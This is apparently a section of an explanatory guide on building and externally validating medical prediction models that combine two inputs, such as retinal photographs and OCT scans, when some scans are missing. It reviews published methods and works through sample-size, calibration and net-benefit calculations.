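An OCT scan may be missing because the machine broke down that week, which has nothing to do with the patient. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random". The scan may also be missing because the photograph looked healthy. This is called "missing at random", a confusing name because it means that recorded data explain the gap, in this case the photograph, which the model also receives. If the doctor skipped the scan because the patient reported good eyesight, and the model doesn't receive that information, the scan is "missing not at random".

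Clinicians' decisions influence which data hospital records contain, as Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*. *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025) describes the same problem in cancer data, where gaps often depend on clinical context and resources. Yet existing methods assume that gaps are random, according to Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities*.

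Researchers often make the same assumption in experiments when they take patients with complete data and delete some of it. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025), for example, removes one randomly chosen input from a quarter of the patients to reach "75% completeness". *Interpretable Alzheimer's Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts* (2025) trains on complete data, then withholds either all the PET or all the MRI measurements during testing. This shows how much a model depends on each input, but every patient in the test had both scans.

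At Anna's clinic, 30% of the paired patients have edema. If the team hides the OCT scans of 500 of them at random, about 150 of the 500 will have edema. Only 300 (3.3%) of the 9,000 patients who really lack a usable pair have it. If a patient's photograph shows a faint sign that triples the odds of edema, a model trained on the artificial gaps would give a 56% risk, while the true risk for a patient without a pair is about 9%.

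A team can imitate missing scans more realistically by mostly hiding the OCT scans of patients with clear photographs and good eyesight, but the data still can't include patients whom no doctor would have sent for OCT.

In practice, missing data also tend to come in blocks. *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values* (2026) describes a study of resistance to cancer immunotherapy in which whole groups of patients lacked a source of data. The missing share ranged from 3% for basic clinical data to 70% for another source. Availability differed between centres, so the team compared survival at one centre with survival elsewhere to see whether the gaps were related to prognosis. Any team with data from several hospitals can make this check before choosing a method.

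### Pairs only, or one model per scan

Training on complete pairs alone is safe if doctors chose patients for OCT based only on the photograph. Patients with the same photograph then have the same risk, whether or not they had OCT. If doctors also considered eyesight, the model will overestimate the risk of patients who see well. Training on pairs alone is also the natural choice for a tool meant only for patients who would have both scans anyway. The main drawback is a small training set.

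The alternative is to train a photograph model on everyone with a photograph and an OCT model on everyone with an OCT scan, then combine their outputs. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) does this with several types of brain MRI. Participants with incomplete data help train the individual models, and a common cohort with complete data is used to learn how to combine them. A new patient still needs every input, and according to the paper, the extra participants don't remove selection bias.

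The combination needs real pairs because the right rule depends on how much the two scans overlap. Say the photograph model gives Anna a 30% risk, the OCT model gives her 60%, and 6% of patients have edema. A plain average is 45%. If the scans supplied independent evidence, the odds would multiply:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.43 \times 1.5}{0.064} \approx 10$$

This is a risk of 91%, which is too high because both scans partly show the same swelling. The team can measure the excess only in patients who had both scans. The OCT model was also trained on a sicker group than the photograph model, so the team has to recalibrate it before combining the two.

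*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain averaging can improve or worsen predictions. For death within 48 hours, predicted from four types of hospital data, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.793 for the best single input to 0.830. For an enlarged heart, averaging the chest X-ray with the weaker ECG and blood tests lowered the AUROC from 0.713 for the X-ray alone to 0.705.

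### Hiding one scan during training

A single model can learn to handle missing scans if the software sometimes hides a scan during training, a method called modality dropout. Older versions replace the hidden scan with zeros, while newer ones use a learned placeholder, a list of numbers that the software adjusts along with the rest of the model.

Gu, Saito and Ma (2025), in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, compute three answers for every training patient: one from both inputs and one from each input with a placeholder for the other. Applied to Anna's clinic, their loss is:

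$$L = -\ln p(y\mid \text{both}) - \lambda\left[\ln p(y\mid \text{photograph}) + \ln p(y\mid \text{OCT})\right]$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer for Anna's swollen eye a probability of 0.9 from both scans, 0.4 from the photograph alone and 0.8 from OCT alone. If λ is 1, the three loss terms are 0.11, 0.92 and 0.22, so training mostly corrects the photograph-only answer.

Gu and colleagues used chest CT with patient records. For blood clots in the lungs, a CT-only model had an AUROC of 0.778, and their model reached 0.801 when given only the CT. For lung cancer within a year, the figures were 0.700 and 0.780. With both inputs, the gain for clots was much smaller, from 0.837 with ordinary training to 0.842 with the full method. The placeholder was one of several changes, so it accounts for only part of these gains.

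*Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar placeholder and hides each input with 15% probability in early training. *Context-driven Missing-Modality Learning for Robust Medical Diagnosis with Image-Tabular Data* (2026) argues that one fixed placeholder ignores differences between patients, so it computes a separate one for each patient from the inputs that are present.

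Random hiding assumes that gaps are unrelated to disease. Adding the clinic's 9,000 real gaps to the training data can teach the model that a missing OCT scan is a sign of health, because the placeholder then appears mostly with healthy eyes. That pattern holds at Anna's clinic but would mislead the model at a hospital that has no OCT machine. Liang and colleagues deliberately use the pattern of gaps as a clue to both the patient's health and the clinician's decision, and they add a correction for the bias that remains. Such a model must be checked again wherever doctors order scans differently.

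### Passing knowledge to a one-scan model

If a clinic will have only photographs when it uses the tool, the team can train one model on both scans and then train a second model, which sees only photographs, to reproduce the first model's probabilities. This is called distillation. Two swollen eyes have the same label, but if the two-scan model gives one a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.60, the photograph model learns that the second case is less clear.

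Distillation assumes that photographs relate to OCT in the same way in patients with and without paired scans. The photograph model also can't learn a sign that photographs don't show. In the mortality data, Palo and colleagues trained a model to make its predictions from incomplete inputs match those from complete inputs. On its own, this left the average AUROC with missing inputs almost unchanged (0.812 before, 0.810 after).

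Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PANDA*, pass on something less specific than one patient's probability. Their model uses an MRI scan to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. It learned from 844 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study, with three other kinds of data:

| Extra data | Who had it | Share of the 844 |
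|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and functional test scores | 378 participants | 44.8% |
| PET scans of sugar use in the brain | About 158 participants | 18.7% |
| Measurements of handwriting | 174 people from another study | 0% |

Training has two stages. In the first, networks for MRI, test scores and PET are trained on patients who have more than one kind of data, and learn to turn each patient's data into a point in a shared space. A separate network does this for handwriting. For each kind of extra data, the software separately averages the points of people with Alzheimer's disease and those of healthy people. These two averages, called prototypes, then stay fixed.

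In the second stage, the MRI network trains on all 844 participants. Besides the usual loss, it has a loss that pulls each scan's point $p$ towards the prototype $\mu_y$ of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = -\ln\frac{e^{\,p\cdot\mu_y/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\,p\cdot\mu_c/\tau}}$$

The product $p\cdot\mu$ measures similarity, and τ is 0.07. If a scan has a similarity of 0.30 to the Alzheimer's prototype and 0.20 to the healthy one, the formula gives Alzheimer's disease a probability of 81%. The loss is 0.21 if the person has the disease and 1.64 if not. This step doesn't require PET scans, because all patients with the same diagnosis share a target. A new patient needs only the MRI.

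The team compared several methods on 177 other ADNI participants, 48 of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

| Training method | Participants used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MRI alone | 844 | 0.789 |
| Complete pairs of MRI and scores | 378 | 0.750 |
| Distillation from MRI, scores and PET | 844 | 0.777 |
| Modality dropout with scores | 844 | 0.800 |
| Modality dropout with scores and PET | 844 | 0.799 |
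| PANDA with scores | 844 | 0.790 |
| PANDA with scores and PET | 844 | 0.851 |
| PANDA with scores, PET and handwriting | 844 | 0.868 |

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little in a test of this size. The gain from 0.789 to 0.868 was significant (p = 0.011 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the gain to 0.851 was not (p = 0.119). Training on pairs alone probably did badly because it used fewer than half of the participants, and because 45% of those participants had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 30% of the full training group.

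The full version of PANDA also made fewer false alarms on older scanners with a weaker magnet (1.5 tesla). The share of healthy people it misclassified fell from 52% to 27%, or from roughly 19 to 10 of 37.

A better MRI network made more difference than the extra data. When Bhat and colleagues switched to a network they could train in full, MRI alone reached 0.881, above PANDA's 0.868 with the original network. Adding all three kinds of data raised this to 0.893. Some of that gain may come from a different rule for choosing the final version of the model, since the same rule raised the original PANDA result from 0.868 to 0.875.

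PANDA allows missing data to depend on the diagnosis, but it assumes that the people with extra data are typical of their diagnosis. If only severe cases had PET, the prototype would represent severe disease, and training would pull mild cases towards it. Most of the PET scans came from people whose MRI was done on newer 3-tesla scanners. Adding PET to the test scores raised false alarms on the older scanners from 28% to 40%, the kind of harm one would expect if this assumption failed.

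The AUROC stayed between 0.849 and 0.867 as the team removed pairs, so the paper concludes that 5% to 10% of the available pairs work as well as all of them. But the team used the smaller sets of pairs only to recompute the prototypes. The networks that produced the prototypes had already trained on every pair, so a hospital that starts with a handful of pairs shouldn't expect the same result.

It is also unclear what the MRI network learned from handwriting. The prototypes come from other people and a separately trained network, so they may help only by giving the two diagnoses targets that are far apart. Two arbitrary points the same distance apart would be a useful comparison. In a related experiment, the team copied the angle between prototypes into the MRI network, which did no better than a control with the copying switched off.

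The team also applied PANDA to lung cancer, with microscope slides as the main input and gene activity as the extra data. The AUROC for two-year survival rose from 0.593 with slides alone to 0.628 (p = 0.146, 119 test patients). The C-index, which is similar to an AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by survival time, rose from 0.460 to 0.550 (p = 0.059, 171 patients). Neither gain was statistically significant. Guessing would give a C-index of about 0.5, which is above the slides-only score and within the improved model's confidence interval (0.482 to 0.616), so the improved model may be no better than guessing. Gene activity was available for 99.5% of patients, so this was a weak test of a method for missing data.

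### CT and MRI from different patients

In *A-QCF-Net*, Arunkumar, Firos and colleagues (2025) train a model to outline the liver and its tumours without paired scans. They use a public set of CT scans and a public set of MRI scans with no patients in common. Each training step takes a piece of one CT scan and a piece of one MRI scan. The CT and MRI sides of the network exchange features at several depths, and a learned gate with a value between 0 and 1 controls how much gets through. Both sides then share a set of layers, and the software adds their losses.

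For a new patient, the model receives one scan and zeros in place of the other. The table shows the overlap between the model's tumour outlines and the experts' (Dice score, in per cent). It includes nnU-Net, a standard program that trains on one kind of scan, and Diff4MMLITS, which generates the missing scan.

| Test data | nnU-Net | Diff4MMLITS | A-QCF-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, same source as training | 71.3 | 74.0 | 76.7 |
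| MRI, same source as training | 73.6 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| CT, 3DIRCADb dataset | 66.9 | 64.8 | 69.4 |
| MRI, LiverHccSeg dataset | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.9 |

A-QCF-Net scored highest in every comparison, including those on the two datasets that the team describes as independent of the training data. Its lead was smaller over other methods for unpaired data. One of these, based on distillation, scored 75.8 on CT and 77.4 on MRI scans from the same sources as the training data.

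The evidence that the exchange between CT and MRI caused the gain is weaker than it looks. Removing the exchange lowered the average score for liver and tumour from 86.0 to 78.2. But nnU-Net, which has no exchange either, averages about 82.9 on the same data, so the version without the exchange was an unusually weak comparison. The reported p-values, such as 0.009 for CT tumours, also can't be right if the test was run as described. A two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five pairs of scores, one from each round of cross-validation, can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

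No patient has both scans, so the method doesn't need to explain why one is missing. It assumes that livers and tumours look similar enough in the two groups for training on one to help with the other. The finished model reads one scan at a time, and the team never tested it on patients who had both. The study therefore can't show whether using a CT and an MRI of the same liver together gives a better outline than using either alone.

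### Generating the missing scan

A generator learns from real scans to produce artificial ones, such as an OCT image from a photograph. The team can then train on the completed pairs. If the generator learned from Anna's 1,000 pairs, the team is assuming that a given photograph goes with the same kinds of OCT image in the other 9,000 patients. Edema is nine times as common in the paired group, so the generator may include swelling too often in its images for the rest. Some generators learn from unpaired collections instead, and they can learn differences between the two groups of patients as if they were differences between the two kinds of scan.

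A generated scan also adds no information about the patient. If $x$ is the photograph and $G(x)$ is the OCT image computed from it, then:

$$P(\text{edema}\mid x, G(x)) = P(\text{edema}\mid x)$$

The artificial image can still help in training, because it may make useful features of the photograph easier to learn. But if the photograph shows no sign of Anna's swelling, the generator has no basis for drawing it or leaving it out. A doctor who sees the result might mistake an invented layer of fluid for a real one.

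In the liver results, Diff4MMLITS beat nnU-Net by more than two points on data from the training sources but scored two points lower on the 3DIRCADb scans. Errors in the artificial images are one possible cause, but four other methods that the team does not class as image synthesis also scored below nnU-Net on those scans.

### Whether elaborate methods beat simple ones

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) tests rebuilt versions of 19 published methods for combining inputs on nine datasets of 2,199 to 488,131 cases. Its simple baseline has one network per input and a final network that combines their outputs and ignores any missing input. Every method used the same input networks and a similar tuning procedure.

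None of the competitors reliably beat the baseline. The strongest, Coupled Mamba, had a 30% probability of being better by more than one percentage point and a 67% probability of being practically equal. On a dataset with X-rays, ECGs and blood tests, it scored 0.660 against the baseline's 0.655 but took 17 times as long to train. Combining the inputs was not certain to help either, because the best single input had a 41% probability of beating the baseline by more than one percentage point.

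Rheude and colleagues used the same dataset to test how methods handle missing inputs. Three specialised methods, including one that generates the missing data, did about as well as the baseline at every level of missing data. They removed the inputs at random, so the result may not hold when inputs are missing because of a doctor's decision.

They attribute much of the progress claimed in earlier papers to poor testing. In one prominent example, the same people appeared in the training and test data, and the developers had used the test data to choose their final model. With different people in each set and proper tuning, the simple baseline matched or beat that model.

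Five of the study's nine datasets contain video and speech instead of medical data. Tuning started from settings that suited the baseline, which may have given the baseline an advantage. The comparison also leaves out distillation, large-scale pretraining and contrastive methods (which train networks to give matching inputs similar summaries), so it does not directly test PANDA.

Palo and colleagues' results partly counter this, though they don't present them as a reply. Their model weights each input by how much to trust it and leaves out missing inputs. In the mortality data, its average AUROC with missing inputs was 0.798, compared with 0.775 for modality dropout and 0.783 for Flex-MoE, a more elaborate method. The 95% confidence interval for the lead over Flex-MoE was 0.002 to 0.029, but it covers only variation between five training runs. Flex-MoE also did better on a measure that focuses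 on the rare deaths. For an enlarged heart, the new model practically tied with the best alternative.

The breakdown of the gain partly supports using a simpler method. In development tests on the mortality data, hiding some inputs during training raised the average AUROC from 0.786 to 0.812. The full model, with trust weights and matched predictions, reached 0.825. A team should therefore start with a well-tuned model for each scan and a simple combined model trained with some inputs hidden. A more elaborate method is worth keeping only if it outperforms all of these on the same held-out patients.

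### What only real pairs can show

Unpaired and generated scans can improve training, but they can't show how well a model works on real patients with both scans. Suppose separate tests find that the photograph detects 70% of edema cases and OCT detects 80%. If the clinic flags anyone with a positive result on either scan, it could detect from 80% to 100% of cases. It would detect 80% if OCT finds every case that the photograph finds, and 100% if each scan finds every case that the other misses. Tests on separate groups of patients can't measure this overlap. Generated OCT scans can't be used to measure it either, because they are made from the photographs and are likely to repeat their errors.

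Anna's clinic should therefore set aside pairs for testing before it trains anything, including a generator or a set of prototypes. If it holds back 100 of its 1,000 pairs, about 30 of those patients will have edema, and a measured sensitivity of 90% will have a margin of error of about 11 points. Holding back 400 pairs reduces the margin to about 5 points but leaves only 600 for training. The thousands of patients with one scan can make up some of that loss.

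## Designing an external validation for a model with two inputs

The pairs that Anna Berg's clinic sets aside can show how well the model works on the clinic's own patients, but the team needs pairs from another hospital to learn whether it works elsewhere. Most teams that build multimodal models never test them on data from another hospital.

### What published studies have tested

Of the 432 papers that Schouten and colleagues reviewed, 82% validated their models only internally. Many teams had public datasets but usually trained on them instead of keeping them for external testing. Three of the 25 papers on eyes and ears included external validation. Across all 432 papers, 69% left out every patient with a missing modality, and 22% never compared the combined model with a single-input model.

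Feng's more detailed audit of October 2026 covers 177 studies that compare a multimodal model with a simpler one. Of these, 81 came from an earlier systematic review, whose search ended in January 2025. The other 96 came from a PubMed search that found 926 records published between then and September 2026. A large language model screened the records by title and abstract. Feng drew random samples from both the accepted and the rejected records, because some papers report the comparison only in the full text. Feng weighted each sampled study by the number of records it represents, so the percentages for recent studies are estimates.

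| What the study did | Older studies | Recent studies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a separate model for every input | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Gave the uncertainty of the gain | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Tested the gain on external data | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Assessed calibration | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Analysed usefulness for a decision | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Tested the model with a modality withheld | 3.7% | 7.2% |
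| Measured the cost or burden of the extra input | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Evaluated the model prospectively | 0% | 0% |

The median gain in AUROC was 0.042, and half of the gains lay between 0.020 and 0.100. The largest, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, much worse than guessing. Only about 12% of the studies both reported a gain's uncertainty and confirmed the gain on external data. Even so, 84% of the older studies and about 88% of the recent ones claimed that their model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

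Most of these models combined images with clinical records, so the audit is weaker evidence about models that read pairs of scans. Feng also coded the studies alone, although a second reviewer recoded 36 of them and agreed on 94% when judging whether every input had its own model. The audit found no prospective evaluations among the 96 recent studies, but the true share could still be nearly 4%. Schouten and colleagues describe a pancreatic cancer model that its developers tested on prospective data and in a crossover trial with endoscopists.

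### Naming the patients and the decision

The protocol for an external validation should start with one sentence stating how the tool will be used. For Anna's clinic it could be: "In adults with diabetes who come for a yearly photograph, the tool recommends referral within a month if the risk of macular edema is 10% or more." This sentence determines who belongs in the test. The tool is meant for everyone who has a yearly photograph, so the second hospital has to supply data on all of them, including people whose doctors never ordered OCT.

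The hospital should then take all eligible patients from a fixed period. A balanced set of 100 patients with edema and 100 without needs fewer scans, but because half of the patients are ill, the predicted risks will look far too low, and the share of flagged patients who have edema will be far higher than in a real clinic. A team can correct for this if it knows the true prevalence. Picking cases by hand is worse, because people tend to pick clear ones, and adjusting for prevalence can't correct that.

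### Checking that the outside data are new

A dataset with a different name and country of origin can still contain the training images. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) used a public collection of 7,216 MRI images to train six models to recognise brain tumours. For the external test, Asare chose a separately published set of 5,941 images, described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. Of these, 4,266 (71.8%) were near-duplicates of images in the first collection, which left 1,675 for the test.

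A model that got every duplicate right but only 80% of the new images would have an accuracy of about 94% on the full set (0.718 × 100% + 0.282 × 80%).

The same fault existed within the public collection, where about 36% of the images in the official test folder had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Asare could recover the patient's identity for 305 test images, and 296 of those came from patients who also appeared in training. The six models scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test folder, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 images with no known duplicate or shared patient.

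Asare screened for duplicates in two steps. Software first reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and flagged any two images whose fingerprints differed in at most six bits. It then shrank the flagged images to thumbnails and kept only pairs whose pixels had a correlation of at least 0.95. The second step matters because all brain scans look somewhat alike. In the public collection, the fingerprints flagged 8,922 pairs of images, and the pixel comparison confirmed 5,786. Ten of the confirmed pairs had conflicting labels, so the screen also helps check the annotation with little extra work.

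A team whose model takes two inputs has to run this screen separately for each one. If a patient's OCT scan was in the training data but the photograph is new, the model may still have memorised the OCT scan. Image matching also misses a patient who moved from Anna's clinic to the second hospital and had new scans there. The two hospitals should therefore compare patient identifiers too, using scrambled codes if they can't share names. If part of the model was pretrained on public images, the team should check those images too.

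### Fixing everything before the test

By the time the second hospital runs the model, the team should have written down and dated every choice that could change the score:

- the exact version of the model, and how the software prepares each image
- the predicted risk at which the tool flags a patient
- the pairing window, the order of the scans and the rule for patients with several pairs
- the label crosswalk and the reference standard
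- what the tool does when a scan is missing or unreadable
- the main measure of success and the models it will be compared with

The crosswalk is the easiest item to leave until later, because the team may not know the second hospital's categories at the start. Even then, someone who hasn't seen the model's output can write it from the hospital's annotation rules.

Three possible windows, two crosswalks and three cut-offs make 18 versions of the same test. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 90% in every version and each result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the 18 results were independent, the best would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The real error would be smaller because the versions share most of their patients, but a team that reports the best result will still tend to overstate the model's sensitivity.

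Asare measured how much a model can gain by adapting to a test set. A formula that combined the outputs of all six models reached 95.75% accuracy when it was fitted on separate validation images, about the same as the best single model. It reached 97.50% when it was fitted within the test folder, even though each image was scored by a version of the formula fitted without that image or its known duplicates. The formula had learned how the test folder differed from the training folder, an advantage that a hospital receiving a finished tool does not get.

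The team may well decide afterwards that the model needs a different cut-off at the second hospital. The team can make that change, but the changed model's score on the same patients does not count as external validation.

### A separate model for each scan

The team needs to freeze three models, one that reads both scans, one that reads only the photograph and one that reads only OCT, and test all three on the same patients. Testing only the combined model can't show whether adding the second scan improves performance. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 for the photograph, 0.90 for OCT and 0.92 for both. A report that leaves out the OCT model would show a gain of 0.12, although the combined model improves on OCT alone by only 0.02.

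Feng found that the average gain in AUROC across the literature was 0.046 in studies that trained a separate model for every input and 0.080 in the rest. After adjustment for test-set size, external testing and period, the difference was 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056). Studies that skip a comparator may differ in other ways, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the missing comparator inflated the gain. A calculation within 78 of the studies that trained every comparator is more direct. If each of them had left out the model for its strongest input, the average reported gain would have risen from 0.046 to 0.108. If each had trained a model for only one input, chosen at random, it would have risen to about 0.081, almost exactly the 0.080 in studies that skipped a comparator.

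A small gain over a strong model can be harder to achieve than a large gain over a weak one. The median gain was 0.127 where the best single-input model had an AUROC of 0.70 or less, and 0.023 where it was above 0.90. The team should therefore report the AUROC of the best single-scan model next to the gain.

Hiding the OCT scan from the combined model is not a fair substitute for training a photograph model, and Feng does not count it as one. The combined model may have had little training on photographs alone. Anna's clinic could train its photograph model on 10,000 patients but its combined model on only 1,000 pairs. For a hospital deciding what to buy, the right comparator is the best photograph model the team can make, trained on all 10,000 patients. A second photograph model, trained on the photographs from the same 1,000 pairs, would show how much the OCT scan contributes. Training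 both is worthwhile because it adds little work once the data are in place.

### Patients with one scan

Most hospitals will use the tool on some patients who lack one of the scans, so the test should include such patients. The second hospital should supply data from patients who had only one scan, because deleting scans from complete pairs represents them poorly, for the reasons given in the previous section. The report should give results for patients with both scans, those with only a photograph, those with only OCT, and everyone together.

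At Anna's clinic, 600 patients have edema, and 300 of them have a usable pair of scans. The tool finds 270 of those 300, or 90%. If it uses the photograph alone for the other 300 and finds 150 of them, its sensitivity across the whole clinic is 420 of 600, or 70%. A tool that gives no answer without both scans would find only 270 of the 600, or 45%.

These patients also need a reference standard, which is expensive to obtain. Among the clinic's patients without a pair, 3.3% have edema. Measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 10 percentage points requires 81 patients with edema, so a doctor would have to examine about 2,430 people. A smaller random sample is still useful because it shows how often the tool raises a false alarm in this group.

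### How many patients

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the condition. For an expected sensitivity $s$ and a margin of error $d$, that number is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients with edema. If 12% of the pairs at the second hospital have edema, roughly the share in the Norwegian clinic described earlier, that takes about 1,160 pairs. If 23% of patients with the first scan also have the second, as in the Taiwanese heart study, the hospital has to start with about 5,000 patients.

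All of these numbers are minimums. By chance, 1,160 pairs could contain as few as 117 cases or as many as 161. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the same margin takes 246 cases. The hospital will also lose some pairs to unreadable images. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, suggest inflating the target to allow for missing data. For example, a study that needs 949 patients and expects to lose 5% should recruit 999. Inflating the target is sensible for a few random gaps, but it would be a mistake to use it for the 77% of patients without a second scan, because they differ from the patients who have both.

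The median test set in Feng's audit had 216.5 patients in the older studies and 150 in the recent ones. At 12% prevalence, 18 of those 150 patients would have the condition. If the model finds 16 of them, its sensitivity is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 97%. Many of the test sets probably had a larger share of patients with the condition, but even if half of the 150 had it, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% would be about plus or minus 7 points.

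Calibration has its own formulas. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, start with the ratio of observed to expected cases, $O/E$. If a model predicts 100 cases of edema in total and 120 occur, the ratio is 1.2 and the predicted risks are too low on average. With $\varphi$ as the share of patients who have the condition, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

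$$SE\left(\ln\frac{O}{E}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{O}}$$

For 1,160 pairs with 139 cases, the standard error of the log observed-to-expected ratio is √(0.88/139), or 0.080. If the true ratio is 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.17. A hospital where the model predicts an average risk of 12% could then say that the true average lies between about 10% and 14%. With 150 pairs and 18 cases, the range would widen to about 8% to 19%.

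A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, with risks too high for some patients and too low for others. The calibration slope, $\beta$, detects the most common pattern. It comes from fitting this equation to the new patients:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta L$$

Here $L$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model predicts, and $p$ is the actual risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. Overfitting often causes this. The standard error of the slope in a test with $N$ patients is:

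$$SE(\beta) = \sqrt{\frac{A}{N(AC - B^2)}}$$

For a well-calibrated model with predicted risk $r$, $A$ is the average of $r(1-r)$ over the patients, $B$ is the average of $L\,r(1-r)$ and $C$ is the average of $L^2\,r(1-r)$. Riley and colleagues obtain the three averages by simulating a million patients whose risks follow the distribution the team expects. When patients have similar predicted risks, the slope is hard to measure and the team needs more patients.

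In Riley and colleagues' example, a model for blood clots in the leg needs 2,407 patients for a confidence interval 0.2 wide. The same method gives $A$ = 0.067, $B$ = −0.086 and $C$ = 0.259 for an invented edema model with an AUROC of 0.90 and a prevalence of 12%. This assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve of the same width in patients with and without edema. Riley and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unrealistic, so a team that knows the spread of its own model's predictions should use that instead. The table shows the precision a team could expect when validating a model like the invented one.

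| Pairs | With edema | Sensitivity of 90% | O/E ratio of 1 | Slope of 1 | AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 18 | ± 14 points | 0.65 to 1.54 | 0.58 to 1.42 | ± 0.08 |
| 217 | 26 | ± 12 points | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.65 to 1.35 | ± 0.07 |
| 1,160 | 139 | ± 5 points | 0.86 to 1.17 | 0.85 to 1.15 | ± 0.03 |
| 2,600 | 312 | ± 3 points | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.90 to 1.10 | ± 0.02 |

The calibration slope usually determines how many patients the study needs. In the 2024 article, validating a model for patients with COVID-19 required 347 patients for a precise AUROC, but 949 for a slope interval 0.3 wide and 2,137 for one 0.2 wide. Riley and colleagues doubted that the narrower interval justified the extra patients. They also simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to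 100% across the tests. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can leave calibration estimates imprecise.

Showing that two scans are better than one can take more patients than measuring the sensitivity of either model. Suppose the second hospital has 139 patients with edema. The combined model finds 125 of them and the OCT model finds 118, a difference of 5 points. Both models find 113 of the same patients, so the comparison depends on the 12 that only the combined model finds and the 5 that only the OCT model finds. A split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time if the models were equally good, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 11 points. For an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size, the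 team would need about 380 patients with edema, which would mean collecting more than 3,000 pairs of scans.

If the team can't find that many, it should still run the test and publish the interval. An interval of −1 to 11 points for the difference is useful to the next team, which can pool its own patients with these.

### A ranking that changed with forty patients

In *Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status*, Moon, Song and Kim (2026) used microscope slides and measurements of gene activity from 401 men with prostate cancer to compare how well each predicts tumour grade, on a scale from 1 to 5. They set aside 41 patients and tested each model on them once. Weighted kappa between the predicted and true grades was 0.84 for gene activity and 0.44 for slides, so gene activity appears to be clearly the better predictor.

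They then used cross-validation on all 401 patients. This method splits the patients into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every patient has been tested. Kappa was now 0.61 for slides and 0.59 for gene activity, so the ranking had reversed.

The models differed somewhat between the two tests, so Moon and colleagues say the comparison is not controlled. The second result is also close to a tie, and gene activity was still slightly ahead on another measure of accuracy. The larger analysis therefore doesn't firmly establish that slides are better, but it does suggest that the gap of 0.40 in the small test was due to chance. That test had 41 patients across five grades, or about eight per grade, so a few unusual tumours could change the score a lot.

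A hospital that relied on the result from the 41 patients might have paid for gene tests and stopped using the slides. Cross-validation protects against this kind of chance result within one dataset, but it does not replace an external test, because all 401 patients came from the same collection. The team had no outside cohort with both inputs.

### Net benefit

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a clinic has to decide whom to refer. Net benefit scores the model on that decision. The clinic first chooses a threshold risk $t$ at which referral becomes worthwhile. Riley and colleagues give the formula, where $TP$ is the number of patients with the condition whom the model flags, $FP$ is the number it flags without the condition and $N$ is the total:

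$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The threshold determines the weight of a false alarm relative to a case found. A clinic that refers patients at a risk of 10% is willing to see nine healthy people to find one with edema, so each false alarm counts as 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, of a case found. At a threshold of 50%, it would count as much as a whole case.

The next table applies a 10% threshold to the 1,160 pairs at the second hospital. The counts are invented and continue the example above.

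| Policy | Cases found (of 139) | False alarms (of 1,021) | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everybody | 139 | 1,021 | 22 |
| Photograph model | 104 | 126 | 78 |
| OCT model | 118 | 90 | 93 |
| Model with both scans | 125 | 180 | 91 |

The combined model finds seven more cases than the OCT model but raises 90 more false alarms. At this threshold, those false alarms count as much as ten missed cases, so the clinic would do slightly better with OCT alone, even if the combined model had the higher AUROC. A difference of 2 per 1,000 is too small to trust in a test of this size, so the team should report its confidence interval. The team should also repeat the calculation over a range of reasonable thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, because clinics disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable.

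Net benefit also falls when a model is badly calibrated. In the ovarian tumour example near the start, once the predicted risks are divided by 100, the model would flag nobody at the 10% threshold, so its net benefit would be zero.

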